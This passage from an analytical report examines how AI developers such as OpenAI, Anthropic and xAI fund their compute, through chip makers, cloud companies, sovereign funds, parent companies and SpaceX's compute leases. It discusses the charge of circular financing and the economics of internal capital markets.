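OpenAI also had time, because it held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for over two years at the rate it expects to burn money in 2027. The slow round didn't force it to cut its compute spending in 2026, and probably won't in 2027 if its forecasts hold. But if the July projection of $278 billion still stands, OpenAI will need about $193 billion of outside money between 2028 and 2030. Its existing cash and the autumn round might cover $60 billion of that, leaving roughly $130 billion to raise, more than it raised in March.

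## Cloud companies, chip makers and sovereign funds as investors

Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised about $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. Amazon and Nvidia also sell compute to OpenAI, so they can gain from investing in it even if its shares do badly. Anthropic's largest suppliers own shares in Anthropic for similar reasons. If these suppliers funded every developer that wanted to buy from them, having more revenue than other developers would be much less of an advantage in paying for compute.

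### Why a supplier might fund several rivals

An ordinary investor in a follower makes money only if the shares rise. In the worked example of the parity condition, investors put $135 billion into a follower over three years, and the investment was worthwhile if the follower had at least a one-in-three chance of catching up. A chip maker that invested the same amount would also profit from selling chips to the follower. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July, which means it kept 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If half the investment came back as chip orders at that margin, the chip maker would recover about $51 billion, and the investment would be worthwhile if the follower had a one-in-five chance of catching up.

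The calculation assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. In a shortage somebody would, but funding a follower can still be profitable because it raises prices. In the earlier example with a fixed supply of 12 gigawatts, an extra $30 billion for the follower raised the rent per gigawatt from $12.5 billion to $15 billion, and total rent from $150 billion to $180 billion. A supplier that owned all 12 gigawatts could have invested the $30 billion in the follower, recovered it all through higher rent and kept the shares. A supplier with a fifth of the market would have recovered only $6 billion. Funding a follower therefore makes most sense for a supplier that dominates its market, as Nvidia does.

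Suppliers also don't want to depend on one customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when the company reported its July results that a single lab had been driving construction a year earlier, and that many were now doing so. Nvidia has contributed to this change by investing in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Cloud companies have another reason to invest, because they resell the models. A business that wants to use Claude may choose a different cloud if its current one doesn't offer it.

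On the other hand, the leading developer is the customer most likely to pay its bills, and a supplier that already owns a large part of one developer loses money when a rival catches up. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $24 billion. Amazon has invested in OpenAI anyway, probably because OpenAI is buying so much compute from it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $248 billion of compute contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Anthropic accounts for about $110 billion of that, which leaves roughly $138 billion for OpenAI.

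### The Microsoft and Nvidia deal, step by step

In November 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's best-known backer, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic was still behind OpenAI, with about a third of its revenue for the year. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity, all running on Nvidia's chips.

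If compute costs $12 billion per gigawatt per year, the $30 billion would pay for half a gigawatt for five years.

1. Microsoft and Nvidia buy new shares in Anthropic. Anthropic receives up to $15 billion in cash, which it can spend on anything.

2. Microsoft builds the half gigawatt for about $22 billion, of which $15 billion is for computing hardware. Much of this goes to Nvidia, years before Anthropic has paid its last bill. If Nvidia received all of it, a 75% gross margin would leave it with about $11 billion, slightly more than it had promised to invest.

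3. Anthropic pays Microsoft $6 billion a year, which Microsoft records as cloud revenue. As Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out, money of this kind moves only as the cloud company hands over the capacity. Over five years Microsoft collects $30 billion, while owning half a gigawatt costs it about $21 billion by Epoch AI's model.

4. The signed contract makes it easier to raise more money. Microsoft can show shareholders and lenders $30 billion of future sales. A smaller data centre company with weaker credit could use a contract like this as security for a loan.

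5. Anthropic sells its next shares at a higher price. Its valuation went from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, in a round that included part of Microsoft's and Nvidia's money. Existing investors can then record a gain. Amazon, for example, marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because later investors had paid more, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

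The deal probably explains only a small part of that rise in valuation, because Anthropic's revenue grew even faster. According to AllMind, Anthropic announced annualised revenue of over $5 billion with the first round and $14 billion with the second, so the ratio of its valuation to annualised revenue fell from about 37 to about 27.

The $15 billion investment could cover half of the $30 billion commitment, and Microsoft's $5 billion share could cover a sixth. Renting the additional gigawatt for five years would cost about $60 billion more, and the investment would then cover only a sixth of the total. By November 2026, the amount Anthropic owed Microsoft had grown to at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to capefearadvisors. The $15 billion would pay for 32% of that, and the other $32 billion has to come from customers or other investors. Spread evenly, the whole bill is about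 $7 billion a year, or a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

The investment also arrived slowly. An unspecified amount came in February 2026, and in November Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares and Microsoft bought $1 billion. capefearadvisors infers that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled its promise from the year before. If so, either the February money came from Microsoft or Nvidia has now invested more than it promised. Anthropic benefited from the delay, because at February's valuation Nvidia's $10 billion would have bought about four times as large a share of the company. A follower that needed the money to rent compute could not have waited a year.

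### Who has funded whom

The table keeps money that investors have paid apart from money they have promised but may not have paid.

| Investor | Paid to Anthropic ($ billion) | Promised to Anthropic ($ billion) | Paid to OpenAI ($ billion) | Promised to OpenAI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Google | at least 20 | 20 to 30 | none known | none known |
| Microsoft | at least 1 | up to 5 | about 13 | none known |
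| Nvidia | at least 10 | none known | unclear | 30 |
| SoftBank | none known | none known | over 30 | 30 |

By AllMind's count, Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic consists of $8 billion of convertible notes and two $5 billion share purchases in 2026. The remaining $15 billion becomes available as Amazon delivers compute to Anthropic, and the offer expires in the spring of 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

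Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). It bought another $10 billion of shares in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that part of that purchase counted toward earlier promises, so between $20 billion and $30 billion of the promised money is left. Google or Microsoft may have paid more than the table shows, because Anthropic's May round included $10 billion from unnamed cloud companies.

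*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives the widely reported total of $13 billion for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The other OpenAI figures come mainly from company announcements in early 2026. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions, while SoftBank was to pay $30 billion in instalments over the year. Nvidia has probably paid most or all of its $30 billion. It bought $58.1 billion of other companies' stock in the first nine months of its financial year, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

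If OpenAI hasn't yet met Amazon's conditions, it has received less outside capital than its announcements suggest. It would then account for about 32% of the money that it and Anthropic raised in 2026, instead of 39%.

Three of the five investors have funded both developers. Whether they helped the follower can be judged by comparing each developer's share of their money with its share of revenue. In 2026, cloud companies and chip makers promised OpenAI $80 billion and paid Anthropic $46 billion to $56 billion, so OpenAI's share was around 60%, compared with about 39% of the two companies' revenue for the year. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, OpenAI's share of the money falls to 45% to 49%, still above its share of revenue.

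But the suppliers made these promises to OpenAI in February, when it was the leader. It earned 55% of the two companies' combined revenue that quarter, so its share of the promised money was only slightly larger than its share of revenue. Anthropic then overtook it, so the money ended up helping the company that was behind. The November 2025 deal is better evidence that suppliers will back a company that is behind, though Anthropic was already the second-largest developer by revenue and the fastest-growing.

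Suppliers also offer credit, which the table leaves out. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of chip rent. Anthropic owes about $125 billion of rent over five years, so the notes could defer about a third of it. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach of its terms, according to Rijo. Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion of credit support for OpenAI, tied to a campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Credit support costs Nvidia little unless somebody fails to pay, and it is especially useful to OpenAI, which has no credit rating of its own. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the full amount could back more than two gigawatts.

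### The charge of circular financing

In its simplest form, circular financing means one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can use such loops to inflate their market value. Critics also apply the term to suppliers that invest in their own customers. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) mentioned this criticism on the day of the deal, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported similar criticism of Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and CoreWeave.

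Grogan made this criticism most fully in March 2026. Grogan argued that a cloud company buys shares in a developer at a price it helps to set, then earns the money back at a high margin when the developer rents compute from it. The next investors treat that price as a minimum. The cloud company profits from the developer's spending on compute, whereas an ordinary venture investor would press the developer to spend less. On this view, the developers' high training costs existed largely to justify their valuations.

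One way to test the charge is to ask how much of a supplier's sales its own investments could have paid for.

| Contract | Size ($ billion) | Share covered by money paid | Share covered if promises are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Amazon | 110 | 16% | 30% |
| Anthropic with Google | 121 | at least 16% | 33% to 41% |
| Anthropic with Microsoft | 47 | at least 2% | 11% to 13% |
| OpenAI with Amazon | about 138 | 11% | 36% |
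| OpenAI with Microsoft | 250 | 5% | 5% |

So even if Amazon and Google keep all their promises, most of the money for these contracts must come from somewhere else. Most of the money for Nvidia's sales must also come from sources other than Nvidia's own investments. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its financial year (NVIDIA, 2026), $96.2 billion in the second and, according to its November results, $115.8 billion in the third. The $58.1 billion it spent on other companies' stock equals 20% of that total. This percentage overstates the share of sales Nvidia funded through these investments, since some of the money went to companies that buy few chips, but it also leaves out the credit support.

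Whether customers pay for Anthropic's compute matters more than which investors do. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), so at least half of the bill had to come from investors. A year later, compute took 55% of revenue. About 44% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 went through the marketplaces of cloud companies that also supply it, but that money came from other businesses that chose to use Claude.

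The charge fits OpenAI better. Its revenue covered 43% of its costs in the third quarter, and Amazon and Nvidia promised about two-thirds of the money in its March round. Much of what OpenAI pays for compute in 2026 therefore comes from companies that sell it compute. Huang replies that "compute is revenue", because developers now make a profit selling what their chips produce. OpenAI's 2025 accounts support this for the compute that served customers, but not yet for the larger amount that went to research.

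Later events have weakened the part of the charge about valuations. Grogan expected the financing structure to collapse, but eight months later public investors bought Anthropic's shares in its IPO. Anthropic's suppliers paid the same price as the public, and CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher on their first day. No supplier set that price, although public investors can be wrong too.

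Grogan's point about discipline is more convincing. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic takes delivery of more compute, whether or not Anthropic can sell what it produces. Broadcom's notes can pay only for chip rent. Google's terms are stricter because it can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets. A developer offered money on Amazon's or Broadcom's terms may buy more compute than it would with unrestricted cash.

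This year, circular funding helps a follower match a leader's compute as much as any other funding does, because a dollar from Nvidia rents as much compute as a dollar from a pension fund. But the funding could stop. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" because a slowdown in AI would hurt both its sales and its investments. Nvidia would then have less to invest when its customers needed more.

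In the earlier example of a price war, the follower needed eleven times as much outside money to keep its compute, while the leader could cover its shortfall from savings. If a general slump lowered prices as much and suppliers also invested less, the follower would lose compute and the leader would regain its advantage. Supplier finance therefore helps followers most while the market is growing.

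Suppliers may also favor some customers over others. Cen and colleagues describe a worry that deals at the top of the industry create "kingmakers", companies that decide which developers succeed. Anthropic's arrangements limit this somewhat. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic's voting and non-voting common shares at any one time through conversion of its notes, Google's limit is 14.99%, and their shares generally carry no votes. However, a supplier without votes can still send its next batch of chips to another customer.

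### Sovereign funds

Sovereign funds invest a country's savings and can buy very large stakes and hold them for decades. Most don't publish what they paid for shares in a particular developer, so the table mainly shows which rounds they joined.

| Investor | Country | Developers funded | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Helped to lead large rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 |
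| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Led the $30 billion round of February 2026 with Coatue |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Joined the rounds of February and May 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Joined Anthropic's February round and xAI's January round |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | Invested $3 billion in early 2026 |

GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to keep its shares now that Anthropic is listed, according to CNA. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* lists Temasek among many investors in May. Humain is an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund.

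Gulf investors often want data centres in their own countries as well as shares. Humain's investment followed an agreement with xAI to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi built by G42, a company with the same chairman as MGX. Such a site can be worth more to a developer than the investment, because someone else raises the roughly $44 billion that a gigawatt costs to build. But unless the host offers a discount, the developer still has to pay $10 billion to $15 billion a year in rent.

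In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, although he still opposed building large training clusters in the region. He worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other requests, and that the hope of further investment would give Gulf investors some influence. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without such conditions. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority both joined its funding round in February 2026, so refusing to build there evidently didn't rule out Gulf money, though it may have reduced the amount.

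Sovereign funds have mostly joined other investors in funding rounds for the largest developers. They clearly led two rounds, each for whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI had less revenue at the time. GIC led a round for Anthropic shortly before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, and Emirati investors led OpenAI's difficult round in the autumn. Even if the Emirati investors had supplied all of that round's first $11 billion, they would have covered only a quarter of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026.

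Developers further behind have received less. Humain's $3 billion would rent a quarter of a gigawatt of compute for a year. A sovereign fund also has no chips to sell, so it lacks a supplier's extra reason to invest in a weak follower. If it wants to profit from AI whoever wins, it can buy shares in several of the strongest developers, as MGX has done.

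## Google, Meta and SpaceX: compute paid for by a parent company

Google and Meta can pay for AI compute without raising money from a supplier or a sovereign fund. Each company funds its AI unit mostly with money from advertising. The unit can keep buying compute with hardly any sales of its own, as long as the company's other businesses earn enough and its managers agree.

Parent funding replaces outside capital (*X*) in the parity condition. In the worked example, the follower needed $30 billion in year one and $62 billion in year three. A parent that could spare $62 billion a year would cover all of it without a funding round or new shareholders.

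Managers at these companies need little agreement from anyone else to spend on compute, and shareholders who object can sell their shares but can't stop the spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent, Alphabet. Elon Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes at SpaceX after its June 2026 share sale, according to the company's amended prospectus (*S-1/A#2*).

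### How headquarters divides the money

Economists call the way a company allocates money among its divisions an internal capital market. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, compared headquarters with a bank, which can only decide how much to lend to each borrower. Headquarters controls its divisions, so it can give the cash that one earns to another, which Stein called "winner-picking".

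Suppose two divisions could each raise $10 billion as separate companies. The first would turn its money into $11 billion and the second into $15 billion, for a total of $26 billion. If the second could earn the same return on another $10 billion, a parent company that owned both could give it the whole $20 billion and end up with $30 billion.

Stein assumed that the people at headquarters enjoy running a large business. In his model, this leads them to direct money to where it will produce the most, because they benefit from everything the company produces. He also argued that headquarters chooses best among similar projects, since misjudging a whole field doesn't change the ranking within it. By that argument, Google's managers should be better at choosing between two AI models than between AI and self-driving cars.

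A parent company's managers can also look at research that a developer would never show to outside investors. Parent funding therefore avoids much of the problem Myers and Majluf described, in which a company with good prospects can't sell its shares at a fair price.

Three years later, Stein joined the critics. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), which he wrote with Scharfstein, argues that managers of weak divisions lobby hardest because they lose less by taking time away from running their divisions. The chief executive wants to keep them and finds it easier to offer a bigger investment budget than higher pay. Weak divisions then get too much money and strong ones too little.

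A unit funded by its parent can also lose investment when another part of the company does badly. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) found that when the oil price roughly halved in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses too, mostly in units that the rest of the company had been subsidising. An AI unit that depends on advertising revenue is exposed in the same way. A recession could shrink its compute budget even while its models were improving, whereas a developer with its own customers or a large cash reserve could keep buying compute.

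### What Google and Meta can afford

The table uses the two companies' accounts for 2025 and the spending plans they announced in early 2026.

| $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, 2025 | 165 | 116 |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | 91 | 72 |
| Increase in long-term debt, 2025 | 36 | 30 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 175 to 185 | 115 to 135 |

Anthropic probably spent $31 billion to $36 billion on compute in 2026. Meta's 2025 cash from operations would cover that amount at least three times over, and Alphabet's at least four times, even if neither sold any AI. Both companies could have covered their 2025 capital expenditure without their new loans, although they also returned cash to shareholders.

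The 2026 plans left less cash to spare. At the midpoints of their ranges, Alphabet and Meta each planned to spend 8% to 9% more than their operations had brought in during 2025. If cash from operations grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, by about 31% at Alphabet and 27% at Meta, it would still cover the plans. If it stopped growing, each company would have to borrow, use savings or build less.

A parent's other businesses also make it easier to borrow. In an October 2026 post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers". He runs a company with such revenue, so he has reason to emphasise this advantage.

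Meta has also arranged to keep some of the debt for new construction off its balance sheet. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. The venture was to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections.

1. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%.

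2. Bond investors, led by the asset manager PIMCO, lend most of the money to a company set up for the purpose. Meta isn't the borrower.

3. Meta rents the finished buildings under leases that last four years at first, with options to extend.

4. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays the venture compensation, up to a cap.

Meta owns only a minority of the venture and has signed only a short lease, so it doesn't record the venture's debt as its own. But bondholders still rely on Meta's rent and guarantee. They charged roughly a percentage point more interest than Meta pays on ordinary bonds, and in return Meta can leave if it needs less compute.

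The $27 billion covers a campus of just over two gigawatts, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware. Meta would still need about $60 billion to fill the campus with chips. The joint venture therefore finances roughly a third of the total cost, leaving Meta to pay for the chips, which wear out faster than the rest of the campus.

### How much compute reaches the AI units

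Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Perhaps 4 million of those were running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. The rest is split between its AI unit Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems.

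Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini's customers, uses slightly under half of Google's compute. That would be just under 2 million of Google's 4 million, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI. Google's AI unit may therefore have had no more compute to work with than OpenAI, even though Google owned far more than OpenAI rented.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to outside estimates, about half of its compute in mid-2025 went to frontier AI and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which would leave about 1.2 million for the AI unit. The unit's share has probably grown since then, because Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI later that year. Meta also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

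These shares mean that an AI unit gains much less compute than its parent's budget could buy. At $44 billion per gigawatt, DeepMind would gain about two gigawatts in 2026 if Alphabet spent its whole $180 billion on AI data centres and slightly under half of the compute went to DeepMind. Meta's unit would gain about 1.4 gigawatts from half of $125 billion. Dylan Patel's estimates imply that Anthropic and OpenAI would add about three gigawatts each that year. Google probably pays less than $44 billion per gigawatt because it designs its own chips, but it also spends some of its budget on things other than AI.

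Parent funding has had mixed results. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (spring 2026) argued that only five companies could afford to develop cutting-edge models, and that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, were not succeeding despite their spending. It blamed dysfunction and leadership changes at Meta, and said Google's many established products had held it back. This is close to what Stein's critics would predict. But the assessment is too harsh on Google, which did much better than the other two and was still a frontier developer at the end of 2026.

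### How SpaceX came to fund xAI

xAI started out with investors rather than a parent. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it debt) and $20 billion in January 2026. With the early money it built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed the first 100,000 chips there in about four months. It then began a larger site nearby, Colossus 2.

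SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, paying with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI business.

The table shows whether Starlink, SpaceX's profitable satellite internet service, now pays for the chips. The figures come from SpaceX, which combined the companies' accounts for earlier years as if they had always been one company. Adjusted EBITDA is operating profit before depreciation and some other items, a rough measure of the cash a business produces before it buys equipment.

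| $ billion, except the last row | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA, rockets and Starlink | 5.0 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Capital expenditure, rockets and Starlink | 5.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, AI | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Capital expenditure, AI | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| AI compute at end of period (gigawatts) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses spent slightly more on their own equipment than they earned, so they had nothing left for AI. Investors paid for almost all of xAI's compute, both before and immediately after its merger with SpaceX. The merger mainly gave xAI the ability to sell shares in a much larger company.

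SpaceX used that ability in June 2026, when it sold $75 billion of shares to the public at $135 each. The banks' option to buy more shares brought the proceeds to $85.7 billion after costs. The prospectus listed AI compute first among the uses of the money, ahead of rockets and satellites. xAI would have had to give new investors about a quarter of the company to raise as much on its own at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX gave new investors less than 5%, though its earlier shareholders had already given up part of the company to xAI's shareholders in February.

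The size of the sale depended little on the AI unit's revenue. SpaceX raised about $8.40 for every dollar of annualised AI revenue in the second quarter, compared with $5.40 for OpenAI in March and $1.70 for Anthropic in November. Some of that money was for rockets, but the comparison still shows how little an AI unit's funding has to depend on its sales when a parent raises the money. SpaceX also issued $25 billion of bonds, its first, and had $100 billion of cash and investments at the end of June, according to XTB.

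SpaceX burned $16 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion (Peers, *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*). Its capital expenditure on AI alone was $15.8 billion, according to ICTbusiness. By the end of June, SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its AI business had spent about $42 billion on equipment and buildings since the start of 2023, or $30 billion per gigawatt, though part of the $42 billion went to capacity still under construction.

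### The leases to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

A month later SpaceX agreed to rent Google about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced these terms to a supplement that SpaceX filed on June 5. If SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30 or within a one-month grace period, Google could end the deal immediately or accept fewer chips and pay proportionally less, according to the filing as quoted by PYMNTS.

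Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged their deal. The table compares the original terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Anthropic, first terms | Anthropic, by October | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $0.92 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
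| Total if nobody ends it early | $44 billion to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 | after December 31, 2026 |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip, more than twice the $3,800 in Anthropic's first agreement. Google is probably paying more for newer chips, since Colossus 1 contains many H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

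The notice clauses make the totals much less certain than they look. The first Anthropic terms and the Google lease together totaled about $75 billion, but SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed that quarter. The smaller figure presumably excludes most of the months a customer could still cancel.

SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third, and the company made an operating profit of $2.8 billion, its first since the share sale (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of all revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Without that customer's rent, and with the same costs, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion.

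Anthropic, the developer with the largest revenue, also depended on the arrangement. It spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, slightly less than the $10.6 billion estimated in the comparison with OpenAI. If Bloomberg is right, about half of that spending went to SpaceX, a rival that investors had funded to catch up with Anthropic.

### Using compute or renting it out

A parent with a gigawatt of compute can give it to its own AI unit or rent it to another developer. It should rent the gigawatt out if

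$$p > m + V$$

Here, per gigawatt per year, *p* is the rent, *m* is what the AI unit would keep from selling its models after every cost except compute, and *V* is the value the parent places on the better models it could develop with that gigawatt. *V* includes any profit from overtaking the leader later and the harm done by helping a rival.

In the worked example, the follower keeps $12 billion from each gigawatt and the leader keeps $18 billion. The leader can therefore pay up to $18 billion per gigawatt in rent, and a deal is possible unless the follower sets *V* above $6 billion. A parent that expects AI to improve itself rapidly should set *V* very high and keep its compute, while a parent that doubts its own AI unit should rent its compute out.

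Suppose the follower has raised $30 billion to match the leader, so each has 7.2 gigawatts. Compute then becomes scarce, and the follower rents two gigawatts to the leader for $15 billion per gigawatt, $3 billion more than it would earn from its own customers. The leader covers the rent from sales. The follower's investors make money, but the follower now has 5.2 gigawatts to the leader's 9.2, or 57% as much. If it had never raised outside capital, it would have had 4.8 gigawatts to the leader's 7.2, or 67%.

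The parity condition therefore has to count only compute the follower uses itself. Each gigawatt the follower rents to the leader widens the gap by two gigawatts, because the follower loses one and the leader gains one. The effect is smaller if the leader could have found the same compute elsewhere. It disappears if the follower built the gigawatt only because the leader had promised to rent it.

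SpaceX had an unusually easy choice between renting out its compute and using it itself. Its AI business, which includes X's advertising, had revenue of just under $1 billion in the second quarter, excluding cloud leases. Even if it used only half a gigawatt to earn that, its revenue was less than $8 billion a year per gigawatt. Patel estimates that SpaceX rents out compute for $25 billion to $40 billion a year per gigawatt. To turn down even the lowest of these rents, SpaceX would have had to believe that a year's work on its Grok models would add at least $17 billion per gigawatt to its future profits.

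In Stein's model of winner-picking, a company's headquarters moves money to the best project inside the company. SpaceX could also sell the use of its compute to the best project outside the company. Investors who bought xAI shares in January to back Grok had no power to keep the chips in use for Grok.

### Spare capacity or a lasting pattern?

SpaceX may have signed the leases because it had built more compute than it could use at the time. Its first prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. xAI was moving its training to Colossus 2, which left Colossus 1 free. Second Thoughts wrote that xAI was too unimportant and was losing too many key staff to use Colossus 1.

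The terms also fit this reading. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", so SpaceX evidently wanted to be able to take the chips back. It told regulators that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models. Google called its lease a short-term bridge while it met unexpected demand for Gemini Enterprise, according to Particle News. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

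Meanwhile, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which gives it another use for its compute. Cursor brings customers who use a lot of AI, as well as data for training Grok, so it should raise both *m* and *V*. If it succeeds, SpaceX will have more reason to keep its chips.

However, spare capacity doesn't explain what happened after May. SpaceX dropped the word "unused" from later versions of its prospectus, which refer to "a portion of the compute capacity". The monthly price of the Anthropic deal rose by a factor of two and a half, and SpaceX gave up the right to reclaim the chips before 2027. At Patel's rents, $3.1 billion a month pays for 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts, which is far more than a leftover site. SpaceX was building fast, but it had only 1.4 gigawatts in total in June.

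SpaceX now says it can earn a return on its data centres in two ways, from its own AI and from renting out compute. It told investors to expect more rental contracts. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argued that the Anthropic deal proves the data centres are valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. That is good for SpaceX's shareholders, but it weakens the assumption that money invested in a follower will pay for the follower's own AI.

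Google's behaviour is better evidence of a lasting pattern, because Google was short of compute. It rented chips from SpaceX at a very high price while still supplying Anthropic, whose commitments to Google's cloud had reached $121 billion. A 2025 contract for Google's chips cost about $10 billion per gigawatt per year, well under half the lowest rent Patel gives for SpaceX. Google was apparently renting out compute cheaply under long contracts while paying much more to rent extra compute at short notice. Its cloud business has its own customers and revenue targets, and its stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to keep supplying a rival.

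Meta is the main exception. It earns little from its AI models and, by the reasoning above, should rent out its compute. Instead it has rented extra compute from other companies. Zuckerberg seems to put a high value on having a frontier model, and nobody at Meta can overrule him. Meta can also make profitable use of any chips its AI unit doesn't need by running its recommendation systems on them. SpaceX has no such use for spare chips on the same scale.

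Scarce compute also doesn't always go to the developer with the most revenue from its models. Google almost certainly isn't that developer, and SpaceX's other customers include Reflection AI, which is much smaller. A company renting out compute looks for the customer who will pay most. That tends to be the developer with the most revenue when it also earns the most per gigawatt and its own data centres are late, as Anthropic's were in 2026. If new capacity arrives faster than demand grows, rents will fall and more parent companies will prefer to use their chips themselves.

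The pattern therefore looks general, but it depends on a compute shortage and on a parent that doesn't expect its own AI unit to catch up soon. A test will come in early 2027, when either side can first give notice under the Anthropic agreements. If Anthropic leaves and SpaceX uses the chips for Grok and Cursor, the leases were mostly a stopgap. If Anthropic stays, or another developer replaces it at a similar price, SpaceX is becoming a cloud company that also trains models.

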